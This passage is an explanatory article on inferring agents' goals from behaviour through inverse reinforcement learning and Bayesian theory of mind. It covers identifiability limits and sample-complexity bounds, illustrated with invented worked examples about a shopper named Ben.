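# Inferring Goals from Behaviour: How Much Data Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Machine Theory of Mind Need

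## What it means to infer a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine, and the observer is the person or system that draws the inference. Machine theory of mind is the wider ability of a computer system to attribute goals, beliefs and perceptions to other agents and use these to predict what those agents will do. Engineers have used such inferences to help robots anticipate where pedestrians are heading, and some AI safety researchers want machines to learn human values in the same way. How much behaviour the observer must see depends on what the observer already knows and which agents that knowledge is about.

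*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can holds tuna, perhaps because he misread the label. His hand makes the same movement in both cases. Producing an action takes both a goal, which is what the agent is trying to bring about, and a belief, which is what the agent takes to be true. An observer who wants to know Ben's goal therefore also has to infer what he believes. A wrong inference can matter when circumstances change. If someone else does Ben's shopping next week and relies on the observer's mistaken guess that he wants anchovies, Ben will get anchovies instead of tuna.

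### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step. It has these parts:

- A state is everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next.
- An action is one of the options open to the agent in a state.
- The transition probabilities give, for each state and action, the chance of each possible next state.
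- The reward function assigns a number to each state or action according to how much the agent wants it.
- The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that shrinks rewards lying further in the future. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is one recorded sequence of an agent's states and actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses golf as an illustration. The state consists of the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot. The transition probabilities express the player's uncertainty about where the ball will land, which is greater for difficult shots. Each stroke carries a penalty of 1, so a good policy completes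 the course in few strokes.

In this model, reinforcement learning takes the rewards as given and looks for a policy that collects as much of them as possible. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the reverse problem. As Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023) describe it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, the observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs if needed, and a model of the environment if available. From these, the observer has to determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

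Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They gave three algorithms. Two assume that the observer knows the agent's entire policy, including what it would do in states it has never visited, which is equivalent to having unlimited behavioural data. The third uses a finite set of trajectories, which Ng and Russell considered more realistic. Many reward functions fit the behaviour even when the entire policy is known. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that a reward of zero everywhere is always one of them.

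Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual reason for inferring the reward function instead of copying the policy, which would also reproduce the behaviour. A policy fits one environment, and a slight change there, such as more noise in the effects of actions, is likely to make it useless. The reward function still applies after the change, so the agent or its imitator can use it to make a new plan. If the shop moves the anchovies to another aisle, an imitator that knows the shopper wants anchovies can plan a new route, but the rule "turn left at the bread" no longer works.

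The observer can also reduce the number of unknowns in advance, usually by describing each state and action with a short list of features and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of them. For a driver, the features might be speed, distance to other cars and time lost. The observer then estimates one weight per feature instead of one number for each of thousands of states. This saves data only if the list contains what the agent cares about.

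### From wants to actions and back

To infer rewards from actions, an observer must assume something about how an agent turns rewards into actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this assumption a behavioural model. Ng and Russell used the simplest one, that the agent always acts optimally. People don't always act optimally, so an observer who took this assumption literally would have to reject the correct reward function after one mistake.

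Many IRL algorithms therefore assume Boltzmann rationality: the agent chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability, but sometimes chooses worse ones. In symbols,

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

P(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a now and then follows its plan. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the states that may follow. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes exp(β · Q) for every action open in s and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities. The parameter β (beta) measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. If the Q of two actions differs by 1, the agent is equally likely to take either at β = 0, but takes the better one 2.7 times as often at β = 1 and about 55 times as often at β = 4. Ruiz-Serra and Harré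 describe β as the level of rationality that the observer attributes to the agent. They justify the exponential form on the grounds that, among all the ways of spreading probability over the actions with the same average Q, it adds the least further information.

Beliefs enter the rule through Q, because the agent predicts an action's results from its own beliefs about the world, which may be wrong. If Ben wants tuna and thinks the can holds tuna, taking the can has a high Q for him, whatever is in it.

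Inverse planning means inferring goals and beliefs by asking which of them would make the observed actions sensible. It usually takes the form of Bayes' rule:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

The last factor is the prior, the probability the observer assigns to a combination of goal and belief before seeing the agent act. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with this goal and belief would have acted as it did, which is given by the Boltzmann rule. Their product, scaled so that the values for all combinations add up to 1, is the posterior, the probability the observer should assign to the combination after seeing the agent act.

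Here is the rule applied to Ben, with invented numbers. Suppose that 30% of the people who stop at this shelf want anchovies and 70% want tuna, and that one in twenty misreads a can of anchovies as tuna. Taking the can has a Q of +1 if Ben thinks it holds what he wants and −1 if he thinks it doesn't. Leaving it has a Q of 0, and β is 4. One observer knows nothing about Ben. Another knows that he dislikes anchovies and puts the chance that he wants them today at 1%.

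| Ben wants | Ben thinks the can holds | Chance that he takes it | Observer who does not know Ben: before → after | Observer who knows his dislike: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anchovies | anchovies | 98.2% | 28.5% → 85.7% | 0.95% → 12.5% |
| tuna | tuna (misread) | 98.2% | 3.5% → 10.5% | 4.95% → 64.9% |
| tuna | anchovies (a slip) | 1.8% | 66.5% → 3.7% | 94.05% → 22.6% |
| anchovies | tuna (misread) | 1.8% | 1.5% → 0.1% | 0.05% → under 0.1% |

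From the same action, one observer concludes that Ben wants anchovies and the other that he probably misread the label. De Font-Reaulx describes this effect when he says that knowing of Ben's dislike is evidence of a mistake. The conclusion also depends on how reliable the observer assumes Ben's choices are (β). If the observer who knows of the dislike sets β at 2 instead of 4, a careless grab at a can Ben had read correctly (68%) replaces a misread label (now 27%) as the favoured explanation. The observer can't determine which β is right from this single action.

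### Theory of mind and its mathematical version

Psychologists had studied this ability for twenty years when Russell posed his problem. They call it theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to others and to use these to explain and predict behaviour. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind.

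Researchers disagree on how people infer goals from behaviour. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, lists three main accounts. According to theory-theory, children form hypotheses about other minds and test them against experience, as a scientist would. Cuzzolin objects that storing a separate theory for everyone one meets would be wasteful. According to simulation theory, observers ask how they would act in the other person's place. According to modular theories, the brain has a part specialised for the job, possibly a product of evolution. For the question of data, the accounts differ mainly in where the prior comes from. It comes from the observer's past experience of people in theory-theory, from the observer's own mind in simulation theory, and from the history of the species in modular theories. Under the last two, someone with little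 social experience could start with a good deal of knowledge despite having made few observations.

The mathematical version of theory of mind grew out of work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An early paper, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe's *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, treated understanding an action as inverting a model of a rational agent. Their 2009 paper compared this to vision. Computer graphics produces an image from a scene, and vision recovers the scene from the image. Similarly, planning produces actions from goals and beliefs, and an observer infers the goals and beliefs from the actions. The three researchers wrote that this could be called "inverse planning" or "inverse reinforcement learning", and cited Ng and Russell. Arora and Doshi note that Russell had suggested IRL as a way to model the behaviour of humans and animals.

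The models in the 2009 paper covered only part of what psychologists mean by theory of mind, because they assumed that the agent sees its whole surroundings and that its beliefs therefore always match the facts. That can be true of a walker in a maze, but not of Ben, who misread the label. Baker and colleagues outlined a fuller scheme for later work, in which what the agent can perceive shapes its beliefs and its general preferences shape its current goal. By 2017 Baker and others had a model that inferred beliefs, desires and percepts together. This family of models is now called Bayesian theory of mind.

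*Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (Jara-Ettinger, 2019) proposes that an observer's mental model of another person is roughly a reinforcement learning model, with a picture of the world and a reward function. The observer runs the model forward to predict what the person will do. Inferring what the person thinks and wants is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the observer runs the model backward and weighs the possible explanations by how well they fit the behaviour.

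In practice, the two fields still try to infer different things. IRL research mostly infers the reward function and assumes the rest is known. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a theoretical paper on when one may ascribe goals and beliefs to a physical system, found some methods that need only limited knowledge of the environment, but none that infer an agent's whole mental state from its policy alone. The paper's explanation is that IRL already has too many solutions and requires a lot of computation, even without inferring beliefs.

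### What the reward function stands for

Even researchers who accept the identity disagree about which part of the mathematics corresponds to which part of the mind. Jara-Ettinger observes that the reward function represents the agent's goals in one model, its desires in another and its intentions in a specific context in a third. Ruiz-Serra and Harré use the reward function to represent desires, and use the transition probabilities and what the agent can observe of the state to represent beliefs.

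The distinction matters because the three last for different lengths of time. Ben's intention may end when he leaves the shop, so only this visit is evidence about it. A taste for anchovies may last for decades, and then every visit is evidence. An observer who pools a year of visits to estimate an intention will average over many different ones, while estimating a lasting taste from one visit may lead the observer to conclude that Ben likes anchovies when he was buying them for a neighbour.

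De Font-Reaulx objects instead to the word "reward". In the psychology of motivation, reward is the basic worth of an experience, and the brain uses it to compute the total worth of an outcome, including whatever the outcome leads to. Ben may value the can only because he is making a pizza. An observer of his choice recovers this total, his preference for having the can, rather than the reward behind it. De Font-Reaulx concludes that IRL, strictly speaking, elicits preferences. The point seems right for human beings, and it limits what a recovered "reward function" can do in new circumstances. An observer who knew only how much Ben valued the can could not predict what he would take if the shop had run out of flour.

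One way around the dispute is to give each mental state a separate variable. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, which uses simulated pedestrians in a town with 24 places to visit, in six categories. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences over categories and places, a list of places they believe are open, and one destination for each walk. The destination depends on both preferences and beliefs, so a pedestrian who believes a favourite place is closed picks another of the same kind. The separation is clean because the researchers wrote the simulator and so know every pedestrian's true beliefs and preferences. The paper acknowledges that no record of real people contains this information.

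### Ways of computing the answer

A 2024 review, *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divides IRL methods into those that optimise a margin, those that optimise entropy and those that apply Bayesian updating. Margin methods, which originate with Ng and Russell, choose the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

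Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its total reward, and returns the single reward function that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called one version of this method the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

Bayesian IRL starts from a prior over reward functions and returns a probability for each. If there is little data, the observer can tell from how widely the probability is spread across reward functions.

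A fourth route is to train a neural network on the behaviour of many agents until it outputs a prediction or a mental state directly, without anyone having specified how agents choose. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), which introduced a network called ToMnet, is the standard example. A trained network avoids most of the great deal of computing needed to plan backwards from each new action, but someone must first supply the training examples.

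### Three kinds of data

The invented numbers about Ben came from three places, which correspond to three quantities that people easily lump together as "data".

Population data cover many agents, and from them the observer learns what agents are like in general, for example that 30% of shoppers at the shelf want anchovies, that one in twenty misreads the label, and what value of β is typical. Individual data cover the one agent whose goals are in question, and here they are Ben's known dislike and the can he has just taken. Environment data show what actions lead to, such as what the can contains and what its label looks like. Russell's 1998 statement already listed behaviour and a model of the environment separately. Most methods since then take the environment as given, either as a full set of transition probabilities or through trajectories that reveal it, so counts of the data they need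 often leave out the data needed to learn the environment.

More data of one kind can reduce the need for another. Suppose that Ben reads the label afresh on each visit, with the same one-in-twenty chance of error, and takes the anchovies every time. An observer who does not know him passes 95% certainty that he wants anchovies after two cans. An observer who has heard that he dislikes them needs three, because his choices must first outweigh that information. If Ben is instead permanently convinced that this brand sells tuna, further cans hardly help, because a man who always mistakes anchovies for tuna will take the same can every week as a man who wants anchovies. The observer then needs another type of individual data, such as what Ben does when he opens a can.

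The more alike people are in the relevant respect, the better population data can substitute for individual data. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Spotify, which uses data on what all its users listen to, together with one user's own listening history, to predict what that user will enjoy, including bands they haven't heard before. He doubts that this works for choices that depend on highly personal circumstances, because few other people will have been in the same position.

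Doering and colleagues' pedestrian study shows how much the data count for a single task depends on what is included. Their network estimates a pedestrian's lasting preferences from ten past walks and uses five recent walks to detect false beliefs, since someone who has stopped going to a favourite place may think it is closed. It also receives the beginning of the current walk, so it needs slightly more than fifteen walks from each individual. That figure leaves out nearly all the data the researchers had to collect, because training also required simulated pedestrians, with true preferences, beliefs and destinations attached to every example. For comparison, the researchers built an inverse planner that had no such training. It used a count of where the pedestrian had gone before and a Boltzmann rule for each step, with β tuned on a separate set of walks. The researchers had to give it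 the distances in the town and a correct account of how pedestrians choose their routes, and they regarded its performance as roughly the best attainable on the task.

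## What unlimited behaviour would still leave open

An observer who watches an agent for long enough in every state will know its policy exactly, but a reward of zero everywhere will still fit that policy. So will any other constant reward, as Ng and Russell noticed, because the agent's actions then can't change its total reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that further observation never rules out a constant reward, since an agent that doesn't care what happens may by chance act exactly like one that does.

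Researchers call this a problem of identifiability. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would be enough to determine it. An observer can rule out constant rewards by assuming that the agent cares about something, but many other candidates remain.

### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Suppose Ben spends his Sundays at home, in a café and on the beach. From home he can walk to the café or the beach, and from either he can only go home again. The discount factor γ is 0.5, so a reward one step away counts for half. The walk to the café leads through a park and gives Ben a reward of 2, while the walk to the beach gives him nothing. Time in the café is worth 0 to him, and time on the beach is worth 6.

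With these invented numbers, being on the beach is worth 8 to Ben (6 for the beach and 2 for what comes afterwards). Walking there has a Q of 4, which is nothing for the walk itself plus half of that 8. Walking to the café has a Q of 3, so the beach is the better choice.

Potential shaping gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which can be any number, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to the next state s′. In the table, the potential is 8 for the beach and 0 for the other two places.

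| What Ben does | True reward | Added: 0.5 × Φ(next) − Φ(here) | New reward | Q before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks from home to the café | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 → 3 |
| Walks from home to the beach | 0 | +4 | 4 | 4 → 4 |
| Spends time in the café, goes home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 → 2 |
| Spends time on the beach, goes home | 6 | −8 | −2 | 8 → 0 |

The beach still beats the café by 1, so Ben behaves as before. This also holds if he is only Boltzmann-rational. At β = 1, he picks the beach 2.7 times as often as the café under both sets of rewards. But under the true rewards he puts up with a dull walk because he loves the beach, whereas under the new ones he loves the walk and mildly dislikes the beach.

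Potential shaping works because the potentials cancel. The agent gains γΦ as it enters a state and loses that state's Φ one step later, when rewards count only γ times as much. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent's actions don't affect it. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping always preserves the optimal policies.

Ben has four unknown rewards, but his behaviour reveals only one number, how often he prefers the beach to the café. Three numbers therefore remain free, one for each place. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the general version for agents that follow a form of the Boltzmann rule. With n states and k actions in each, the reward function has n × k entries and the policy supplies n × (k − 1) independent numbers, so n remain free. The observer can choose any values for how good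 it is for the agent to be in each state, and exactly one reward function will then fit the behaviour.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states as a theorem that this freedom remains however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite lists of states and actions to general ones, including continuous quantities such as position and speed.

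### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which changes to the reward would go undetected with different kinds of data. It assumes that the data are unlimited and that the observer correctly models how the agent produces them.

They also let the reward depend on an action's outcome, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose a ferry lands Ben at a north beach half the time and at a south beach half the time. If landing in the north is worth 10 to him and landing in the south 0, the trip is worth 5 on average. It is also worth 5 if the values are 0 and 10, or 5 and 5, so Ben would board equally often in all three cases. Skalse and colleagues call such a change S′-redistribution. It moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing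 the average, and it can set the reward for impossible outcomes to any value.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal agent that shows every equally good action | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| Trajectories of an optimal agent | The same, and almost any reward in states the agent never visits |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent with known β | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
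| Trajectories of a Boltzmann-rational agent with known β | The same, and the rewards for anything the agent can't reach |
| Noisy comparisons between whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials for all starting states, and the rewards for anything the agent can't reach |
| Noisy comparisons between fragments of trajectories, down to single steps | Only the rewards for impossible events |

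An agent that never makes mistakes reveals less than one that sometimes does. If Ben always goes to the beach, the observer learns only that the walk to the café is worth less than 3, given the other rewards. If he goes to the café once for every 2.7 trips to the beach, and the observer knows that β is 1, the gap between the two options must be 1. Skalse and colleagues found the same for comparisons, in which a person sees two recorded trajectories and picks the better one. Noisy comparisons carry more information than perfectly accurate ones, because the frequency of errors shows how far apart the options are. This holds only if the errors follow the Boltzmann formula, and Skalse and colleagues note that human behaviour rarely fits it perfectly.

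Comparisons of single steps leave the least ambiguity about rewards because they separate an immediate reward from its consequences. If Ben were asked to choose between walking to the beach and spending time there, each on its own, he would choose the time there under his true rewards and the walk under the shaped ones. His behaviour on Sundays never reveals this difference because the walk and the time at the beach always come together.

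### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity is mostly harmless if the observer only wants to choose good actions in the environment where the data came from. Someone who plans Ben's Sundays with the wrong rewards from the table will still send him to the beach. Skalse and colleagues confirm this for most kinds of data they studied. The exception is noiseless comparisons, which give only a ranking. Knowing that Ben prefers the beach to the café and the café to staying in the rain doesn't tell a planner whether he would give up the café for a coin flip between the beach and the rain.

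The shaped rewards can lead to wrong predictions when the environment changes. Suppose the council diverts the beach path so that it ends at the café. Ben's true rewards are 2 for the park route and 0 for the beach path, so he takes the park route. An observer using the shaped rewards expects him to take the beach path, because they give it 4 and the park route 2. Attaching the reward to the place Ben reaches instead of the path he takes would not solve this, because the observer has never seen the beach path end at the café and has no evidence of what that is worth.

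Skalse and colleagues prove that when the outcome probabilities of some actions change, rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly can give each of those actions any new worth at all. Suppose the ferry changes its timetable and now lands in the north 90% of the time. Values of 10 for landing in the north and 0 for the south make the trip worth 9, and swapping them makes it worth 1. Values of 123.75 and −113.75 make it worth 100, although all three pairs average 5 on the old timetable. The result requires rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. When rewards depend only on state and action, there is less ambiguity, but the diverted path shows that it can still be enough to reverse a prediction.

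*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk and then disabled two of its legs. One method failed completely because the reward it had learned depended on how the original body moved. Another method, which learns a potential separately and removes it from the reward, let the ant develop a new crawling gait. The second method's guarantee holds only if actions have deterministic outcomes and the reward depends only on the state, conditions that Rawat and Rust consider rare in economic life.

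Economists face the same problem when they predict how people will respond to a new tax or price. They often fill in the missing numbers by assuming they know the reward of one option in every state. In 2026, Lee and colleagues studied readers of serial fiction, who can always stop reading, and set the reward for stopping to zero. Once one reward per state is fixed, the behaviour determines all the others. Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong value fits the observed behaviour as well as one with the right value but may fail in new circumstances.

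Another approach is to prefer simple rewards. Ruiz-Serra and Harré describe how Ng and Russell penalised large rewards, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses assumptions of sparsity and low rank to choose among the candidates. This helps if the true reward is simple in the assumed way. Ben's behaviour, however, fits four reward functions that are simpler than his true one but wrong. Each has a single non-zero entry: he likes the walk to the beach (1), likes the beach (2), dislikes the walk to the café (−1), or dislikes the café (−2).

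Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the choice by estimating the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour. A small error in the environment data changes this set only a little if they allow every reward within fixed bounds, but can change it a lot if they require the reward to depend only on the state. In one of their examples, an agent's chosen action leads to a certain outcome slightly more than half the time, but the observer estimates slightly less than half. However small the error, the set of fitting rewards moves by at least 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, because the observer is wrong about which outcome is more likely.

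### Watching the agent in more than one environment

An observer who has settled on the wrong reward may predict the wrong behaviour in new circumstances, and seeing what actually happens can then reveal the mistake. Suppose that one Sunday Ben is impatient and γ falls to 0.2. The 6 he gets on the beach now adds only 1.2 to the beach walk, which is less than the 2 from the park, so he goes to the café. Under the shaped rewards he would still go to the beach, since 4 minus 0.4 is more than 2, so seeing him choose the café once while impatient is enough to reject those rewards.

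How much an observer can learn about an agent's reward depends on what the observer may vary. Amin and Singh let the observer invent any environment on a fixed set of states and watch the agent behave optimally in it. With well-chosen environments, the observer can learn everything about the reward that could affect behaviour, and the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically. The observer still can't determine the reward's zero point or unit of measurement, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states can't be told from rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard this as superficial, like the difference between dollars and cents. A constant reward also fits any behaviour, so their guarantee covers only agents whose reward is not constant. They also show that when the observer must choose from a given list of environments, picking the most informative one each time works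 nearly as well as possible.

Cao and colleagues need behaviour from only two environments, or from one environment under two discount factors, to identify the reward up to an additive constant. The reward's scale is known because their agent makes Boltzmann-like errors whose size the observer knows. The two settings must differ enough, a condition the researchers call "value-distinguishing". *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of potentials. If one potential in the first setting and another in the second would change the reward in the same way, behaviour in neither setting reveals the change.

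Ben's Sundays fail this test even with two discount factors. Whatever he does, he is at home on every second step, so adding 5 to both rewards at home and 3 to both rewards elsewhere doesn't affect any of his choices. If he could also stay at home for a step, his choices would affect how much time he spends there, and the two discount factors would be enough to determine his rewards except for a single constant. Rawat and Rust mention a related 2021 theorem by Kim and colleagues, which also requires that the environment not force the agent into such a regular cycle.

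The observations can also come from different agents. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland and colleagues, 2022) considers several agents who have the same reward function but act in different environments. According to Rawat and Rust's summary, the learned reward carries over to new environments if the transition probabilities of the observed ones are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The learned reward can carry over even when the observations do not fully determine the true one. Rawat and Rust also cite Yao and colleagues (2024), in whose work the behaviour of experts who plan over different horizons reveals both their rewards and their discount factors.

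An observer still needs variation when other agents are present. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies what an observer can learn about a player's reward when that player responds as well as possible to another player's policy. Observing a single fixed pair of policies may not determine the reward. The paper shows that it can be impossible even to find a reward that would lead to roughly the same responses as the true one. This fits the pattern above, since an opponent who never changes policy is in effect one fixed environment.

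All these theorems assume that the reward stays the same while the circumstances change. This is plausible for a mouse looking for food in several mazes, but much less certain for people. If Ben is impatient because his mother is visiting, he may also care less about the beach that day, in which case comparing it with an ordinary Sunday mixes two reward functions. Using several people instead of one has the same weakness, since they may not all want the same thing.

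### When the observer doesn't know how the agent plans

The results so far also assume the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They call the rule that maps a reward function to a policy a planner. A person's planner contains all their rationality, biases and mental limits. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows the person's whole policy and the environment.

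The observer must now split the policy into a planner and a reward function, and any reward function fits the policy if it is paired with a suitable planner. Ben may be rational and have the rewards in the table. He may have the opposite rewards, −6 for the beach and −2 for the walk through the park, and be anti-rational, so that he always chooses what is worst for him. Or his planner may produce the same actions whatever his rewards are. In each case he goes to the beach. Changing the environment doesn't help, because a rational agent with reward R and an anti-rational agent with reward −R make the same choices in every environment.

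This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to act on Ben's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) on agents that receive corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function that fits Ben's behaviour makes the helper's shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

Scientists often deal with many explanations for the same data by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. One would expect it to eliminate an anti-rational Ben. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates them. Their argument then runs as follows:

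1. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, and the instruction to do so is very short. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that simply outputs the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. A third reverses the signs of both.
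3. Reversing the signs of the true planner and the true reward function takes only a few more characters of code. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.
4. The true pair is probably much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every human bias and its strength. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

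An observer who prefers simple explanations would therefore tend to choose an absurd pair over the true one.

Armstrong and Mindermann present the fourth step only as a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree across cultures, and even with themselves, about what counts as rational. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true pair has the program "0". The argument therefore applies only to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. If the program's running time also counts, at least the pair with zero reward is still among the simplest. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three absurd pairs, but not a combination that uses one of them in some states and another in the rest. Even if the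 fourth step fails, the third still holds, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot reveal what a person wants.

The obvious objection is that people read each other's goals all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. These "normative assumptions" concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Data from more people can't supply them, because a theory that reverses the planner and reward of everyone on Earth fits all human behaviour equally well. Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem either, because an answer is another action, and the observer must assume that people usually say what they mean. This counts against the strictest form of theory-theory, in which children learn about other minds purely from evidence,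 because a child who started without any such assumption could never find out that people tend to pursue what they want.

The theorem doesn't show that the assumptions must be extensive. Boltzmann rationality with a positive β is a one-line assumption, and it rules out the anti-rational Ben. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions will suffice, given enough data. But a short assumption is also crude, and errors in it can distort the inferred goals.

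### Beliefs against desires

Even if the observer knows that the agent is rational, the ambiguity between wants and beliefs in the example of Ben's can of anchovies remains. Armstrong and Mindermann give a sharper example, in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. The two desires are exact opposites here, but each leads her to call when combined with the corresponding belief.

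More behaviour helps here if it comes from the right situation, for instance one in which Alice knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how she decides. If she estimates the odds from the cards, she is after the money, and if she estimates them from Bob's manner, she is after Bob. That would require knowing which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner, and observing the brain doesn't by itself show this.

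Rawat and Rust show that inferring beliefs as well as rewards adds many unknowns. If a person can be in three states and has two actions in each, the policy consists of three independent numbers, but by their formula the discount factor, rewards and believed transition probabilities come to 22 unknowns (or 16, since the probabilities for each action must add up to 1). In practice, researchers therefore assume either the beliefs or the rewards and infer the other.

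In tennis, researchers can supply the reward. Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that a professional server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. This assumption, along with some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, let them infer from the direction of the serves how the players believed each choice would affect their chances of winning.

Most studies of this kind in economics assume what people believe instead of inferring it. Under rational expectations, people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, so the observer can estimate them from environment data and infer the rewards from behaviour. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. It excludes the possibility that Ben has misread the label on the can, so with every can Ben takes, an observer who relies on it will become more certain that he wants anchovies.

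## How many observations the theorems ask for

An observer with a finite record of behaviour can only come close to the right answer, and the record may happen to be unrepresentative. Theorems on sample complexity therefore allow an error of up to ε (epsilon) and a chance of at most δ (delta) that the error is larger. The sample complexity is the number of observations that is enough to meet both limits. Most results give only the order of that number, which shows how it grows with the size of the problem but leaves out constant factors.

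Ben travels around a town with 100 bus stops and 4 lines at each stop, which is an environment with 100 states and 4 actions. An observer wants to know which stops he likes. Depending on the theorem, the observer needs anywhere from a few hundred observations to several billion. Researchers count different things as an observation and make different assumptions about what the observer already knows.

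### Performing as well as the expert

In *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the true reward and looked instead for a policy that comes close in value to the expert's under that unknown reward, according to *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019). The expert is the agent whose behaviour the observer imitates.

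An observer can learn to earn as much reward as the expert without working out the reward function if the reward is a weighted sum of features that the observer can measure. The observer adds up each feature along every recorded trajectory, averages the totals, and looks for a policy that produces the same averages. Such a policy earns as much as the expert whatever the weights are.

The number of trajectories needed then depends on how quickly the averages become accurate. Suppose there are 10 features with values between 0 and 1, and the sizes of the weights add up to 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, 300 trajectories give a 95% chance that all ten averages are accurate to within 10% of the largest possible total. With 1,000 features, the same accuracy requires 530 trajectories. The number of states doesn't affect these figures. The observer learns to travel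 as Ben does, but doesn't learn why he travels that way.

### Learning where the actions lead

Komanduru and Honorio look for a reward function under which the agent's policy is optimal. They assume the observer already knows the policy but not the transition probabilities. In the town, the observer knows which line Ben takes from every stop but not where the lines go, and the same line may end up at different stops on different days. A sample is one observed ride. The observer estimates the transition probabilities from many rides, then picks the smallest reward function under which Ben's line is clearly better than the others at every stop.

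Komanduru and Honorio proved that on the order of n² log(nk) samples are enough for a problem with n states and k actions. For 100 states and 4 actions, this comes to about 60,000 samples.

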